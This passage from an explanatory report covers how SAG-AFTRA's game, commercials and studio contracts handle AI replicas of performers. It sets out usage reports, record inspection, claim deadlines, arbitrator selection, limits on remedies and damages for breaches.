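A complete report on a live character might list only her name, Captain Marr, the use, real-time generation, and the payment, 7.5 session fees. Because the fee is flat, it doesn't show how much she spoke. The offer also tied the report to the game's release and did not clearly require another if the developer rewrote Marr's prompt a year later.

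The union had proposed much more in March 2025. According to a comparison by SAG-AFTRA, the developer would have had to give the performer and the union a copy of each replica character's fixed lines or a count of its shots. It would also have had to tell the union every year how many lines each game had generated live. The employers answered that they could not currently supply everything the union wanted, and offered "commercially reasonable efforts" on request. According to the union, the employers couldn't give an example of such efforts.

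The 90-day report is a firmer commitment than that, but the May offer leaves out the yearly totals, which would have helped the union measure how much work live replicas do. Someone would still have to read the replies to find slurs.

Smaller developers may have to disclose more than the largest companies. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Interactive* (2024), a bulletin for members about a separate contract for independent games, the employer must fully describe how it used the replica's characters and material and must cooperate with the union in determining that use.

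The union plans to use the reports under the main game contract to find violations and, ideally, correct them, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech Technology* (2025). It could compare each report with the performer's consent form. If she agreed to voice only Marr and the report also lists a pirate, the union has found a likely breach. This should catch honest mistakes, but a developer that hides a use from the performer will probably also leave it out of the report.

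### Records and monitoring

Under the commercials contract published by SAG-AFTRA, once a dispute exists or is alleged, the producer must let the union inspect all relevant production reports, records and performers' contracts. The union must in turn share data relevant to its claim, unless the data are privileged or confidential.

A performer can also ask for a copy of any commercial that contains a performance by her replica, though this is less useful if she doesn't know the commercial exists. The actor in the yogurt example could use the copy to check that her replica is floating, as agreed, and not meditating on a mountain.

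The game employers' offer included a right to request information once a year, but only about payments for reusing performances in other games, and only for the previous 12 months. SAG-AFTRA objected that games take much longer than that to make. Federal labor law partly makes up for these limits, since it generally requires an employer to give a union information relevant to investigating a grievance.

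According to the union, the game companies said during the talks that they lose track of performances during development, except for voices and for visual performances in cinematic scenes. But the contract's definitions of vocal and visual replicas cover just those kinds of performance, so developers should find it hard to claim that they lost track of the ones used for replicas.

In its 2024 bulletin, SAG-AFTRA told members that no third party had technology for tracking replicas automatically. In the 2025 commercials contract, the union and the advertisers' committee agreed to recommend that an industry fund pay outside companies to develop an automated monitoring service. The committee will encourage producers to supply the necessary materials and data. The clause sets no deadline and doesn't mention replicas.

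If the service works by recognizing commercials that producers have supplied, it could catch one that is still running after its permitted period. It would miss a commercial that a producer made secretly with a replica of an actor. To find that commercial, the service would have to search for her face or voice, and it might confuse her with someone who looks or sounds similar.

For live speech, the first evidence will often be a player's recording, as it was with Darth Vader. A clip can show that Marr used a slur once, but the union would need the developer's logs to show that she used slurs regularly. The published game terms don't require the developer to keep them.

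### Who can bring a claim, and by when

A performer normally takes a contract claim to arbitration through the union. This spares her much of the expense, because the union and the employer would split the arbitrator's costs under the game employers' offer, but she has to persuade the union to pursue the claim. If she has died, her estate can alert the union. The performer or her heirs can bring state-law claims themselves.

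The union's right to arbitrate claims over independently created replicas in games is less certain. According to SAG-AFTRA, the employers didn't want it to have that right, and their offer stated that no terms outside the subsection on independently created replicas would apply to those replicas. But the offer also made any violation of the whole AI section, including that subsection, arbitrable. The union could also argue that the employers can't have meant the exclusion literally, because the usage-report rule is outside the subsection yet expressly covers independently created replicas. If the ratified contract has the same wording, an arbitrator may first have to decide whether the claim can be arbitrated.

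The commercials contract has strict deadlines. The union must make each claim in writing and identify the provisions that the producer allegedly broke.

| Type of claim | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Auditions, travel and production sessions | Six months after the event, or after the payment if the claim is about pay |
| Unpaid use of a commercial | Six months after its maximum period of use ends or the performer is released from exclusivity, whichever is sooner |
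| Anything else | Four years after the performer knew, or should have known, that she had a claim |

The category of a claim can decide its outcome. For example, if a producer secretly uses an actor's replica in a commercial whose period of use ends on June 30, 2028, and she first sees it in March 2029, she is at least two months too late to claim unpaid use fees. She still has four years to claim that the producer never got her consent, but the producer will argue that this is really a claim for the use fees. Those fees are usually most of what an actor earns from a commercial, so she could win on consent and still recover little.

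### How the parties choose an arbitrator

Under the employers' game offer, the union and the companies would draw up a list of arbitrators with relevant expertise. If they couldn't agree on one for a particular dispute, they would take turns striking names until one was left, starting with the side bringing the claim.

The list must contain an odd number of names so that each side strikes the same number. With five names, for example, the union would make the first and third strikes, and the developer the second and fourth. The developer would choose between the last two names, but this is a small advantage because the union would already have removed the two arbitrators it liked least.

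The parties would have to finish this process within 15 days of the demand for arbitration. The offer set no deadline for the hearing or the ruling, so a live character could keep talking for months while the case continued.

### Whether an arbitrator can order a replica removed

The employers' offer limited the arbitrator's remedy to "monetary damages". Under that clause, an arbitrator who found that a developer never had permission to use an actor's voice could not order the developer to remove it from the game.

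The ratified contract very probably keeps this limit. It was in both sides' proposals in March 2025, SAG-AFTRA marked it as tentatively agreed on May 2, and the employers repeated it a week later. But neither Technology Law nor Davis+Gilbert mentions arbitrators' remedies in its account of the final terms. Davis+Gilbert describes a minimum fee for live use of independently created replicas that the May offer did not clearly include, so the offer is not a perfect guide to what members ratified.

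The parties never fought over the limit on remedies, so it is easy to overlook. In March, the union described the proposed arbitration process as standard in its other agreements. Studio arbitrators may therefore face the same limit, although the union could have been referring only to how the parties choose an arbitrator. The Association of Talent Agents' summary of the 2026 studio terms mentions a right to arbitrate replica violations but not what the arbitrator can order.

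A performer who wants her voice removed can also try to settle with the developer, which may agree to remove it, especially if the case is embarrassing. Or she can sue under a state law such as Tennessee's, which lets courts order an unauthorized use to stop. But federal labor law can block a state claim if the court would have to interpret a union contract to decide it. The developer would probably argue that the whole dispute belongs in arbitration, where removal isn't available.

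### What a breach costs

When money is the only remedy, the size of the award determines whether a company has reason to ask for consent first. If an actor agreed to 200 fixed lines and the developer used her replica for live conversation instead, an arbitrator might award her the minimum fee for live use, about $8,770. The developer would have owed at least that much if she had consented, so the only added consequences of breaking the rule would be legal costs and bad relations with the union.

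She could argue that $8,770 is too low because she would have charged more. An offer of $20,000 from another company for similar work would be good evidence. If she has always refused live work, she has no such price to cite, even though she objects more strongly than an actor who would have accepted $20,000.

Under the 2026 studio contract, if a producer breaks the rules on using synthetics, the union can seek damages that are not "necessarily" limited to what a human would have earned in the role, according to the Association of Talent Agents. For a one-day part, an arbitrator could therefore award more than the day rate of $1,283. The wording sets no upper limit, but it doesn't guarantee a larger award. The association's summary includes no similar wording for replicas.

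The commercials contract is more predictable and probably a weaker deterrent. A producer that uses a synthetic performer mainly to save money must pay the union's benefit plans the equivalent of a human performer's session, holding and use fees. The producer therefore pays roughly what it was trying to save if the violation is discovered, and keeps the savings otherwise.

Under the commercials contract, a producer who pays late owes the performer a daily charge, which can continue indefinitely if the producer still hasn't paid after written notice. The game contract also has late-payment damages that increase after notice, according to Technology Law. That contract requires payment within 12 business days after the performer's services or the completion of her paperwork, whichever is later. The parties could disagree about when that period begins for a replica, since the performer may do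 no work on the day the replica generates her lines.

Advertising performers have a further remedy if someone buys a commercial and doesn't pay them. The buyer's right to use the commercial depends on prompt payment, and the transfer form lets the union respond to missed payments by seeking an injunction, a court order that could stop the buyer from showing it. The paragraph on replicas, added in 2025, doesn't include its own right to an injunction. A buyer that pays on time but uses the replica for something the actor never approved can therefore argue that the union has to rely on arbitration.

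Damages are hardest to calculate when the breach is harmful speech. The commercials contract bars producers from using a replica, without specific consent, to create a performance that "could be offensive to a reasonable person". The published game terms have no such rule, so an actor whose live replica uses a slur must first prove that the slur broke the contract. She must then prove how much it cost her. An email canceling her $6,000 audiobook job because of the game would be strong evidence. Without evidence like that, she might win the case but receive very little.

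### Copies, suppliers and companies outside the contract

Even a court order can't recover every copy. A developer can remove a line of dialogue from its servers, but the line may remain on discs and on consoles that never connect to the internet.

The commercials contract handles old advertisements more practically. A producer may leave one in a social media feed after its period of use without further payment, if the post isn't paid promotion or relevant to a current campaign. But it must take the advertisement down if the performer or the union asks. For advertisers' and agencies' own YouTube channels, the contract generally fixes the price of unauthorized use at double scale, for up to two years. At the current rate for websites and social media, a year's overrun would cost about:

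2 × $3,712.80 = $7,425.60

Neither rule covers copies that members of the public have reposted.

Switching off a live voice may also be "too difficult and too costly" for employers, as SAG-AFTRA had accepted by May 2025. Two months earlier, the union had proposed that consent to live use expire after five years unless the performer renewed it, with an exception for a developer that could prove it was no longer able to update the game. Arbitrators could have been allowed to order removal with the same exception, so the practical difficulty doesn't fully justify limiting them to damages.

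An arbitrator's authority comes from the contract, so it usually covers only the parties to it. TRT World's list of companies covered by the 2025 game deal includes Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions but not Google or ElevenLabs, Epic's suppliers for talking characters. If a voice supplier kept a copy of an actor's replica after the game closed, the union could bring a claim against the game company, but an arbitrator probably couldn't order the supplier to do anything.

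Advertising producers must certify deletion, which should encourage them to get the same promise from their suppliers. A false certificate would also be useful evidence against the producer. But the contract doesn't provide for anyone to inspect the supplier's computers.

In its bulletin for independent games, SAG-AFTRA assured members that a bankrupt company's replicas couldn't be separated from the obligations attached to them, and that it would file grievances against anyone who used one without consent. That assurance is too optimistic if the buyer never signed a union contract, because the union generally couldn't force that buyer into arbitration.

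### Disputes so far

The disputes over Darth Vader, Lovo and Sora haven't shown what an arbitrator would award, because no arbitrator decided any of them.

SAG-AFTRA settles many claims. In March 2025, it said these settlements totaled millions of dollars a year across all its contracts, but it didn't specify how much involved replicas. That May, it asked the game companies to agree that talks about payment for reused performances would not affect claims already pending under the old contract. It didn't describe those claims, so it is unclear whether any concerned AI.

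Settlements may remain private. Under the commercials contract, for example, the advertisers' committee must try to keep the union's claim letters confidential. Confidentiality can protect a performer who fears losing work, but it also makes it harder for other performers to learn what their claims are worth.

### Remedies for each kind of breach

In this table, arbitration is available only against companies bound by a union contract.

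| Breach | Who can act | Where | What can be ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent | Union; performer or heirs under state law | Arbitration or court | Arbitrator in a game case: probably only money. Court: money, and in some states an order to stop |
| Use beyond the description | Union; performer or heirs if the use also breaks state law | Arbitration or court | Same as above, though the state claim may depend on the license's wording |
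| Nonpayment | Union, with notice from either the union or the performer | Arbitration; court if the buyer of a commercial doesn't pay | Unpaid fees and late-payment damages; an injunction against the buyer of a commercial |
| Transfer that breaks the rules | Union | Arbitration against the seller, or a buyer that accepted the contract | Damages; under the studio contract, the seller stays responsible unless the union approved the buyer's finances and the buyer accepted the rules |
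| Harmful live speech | Union, if the speech breaks the contract; performer, if it breaks state law | Arbitration or court | Arbitrator in a game case: probably only money, with proof of loss. Court: possibly an order to stop |
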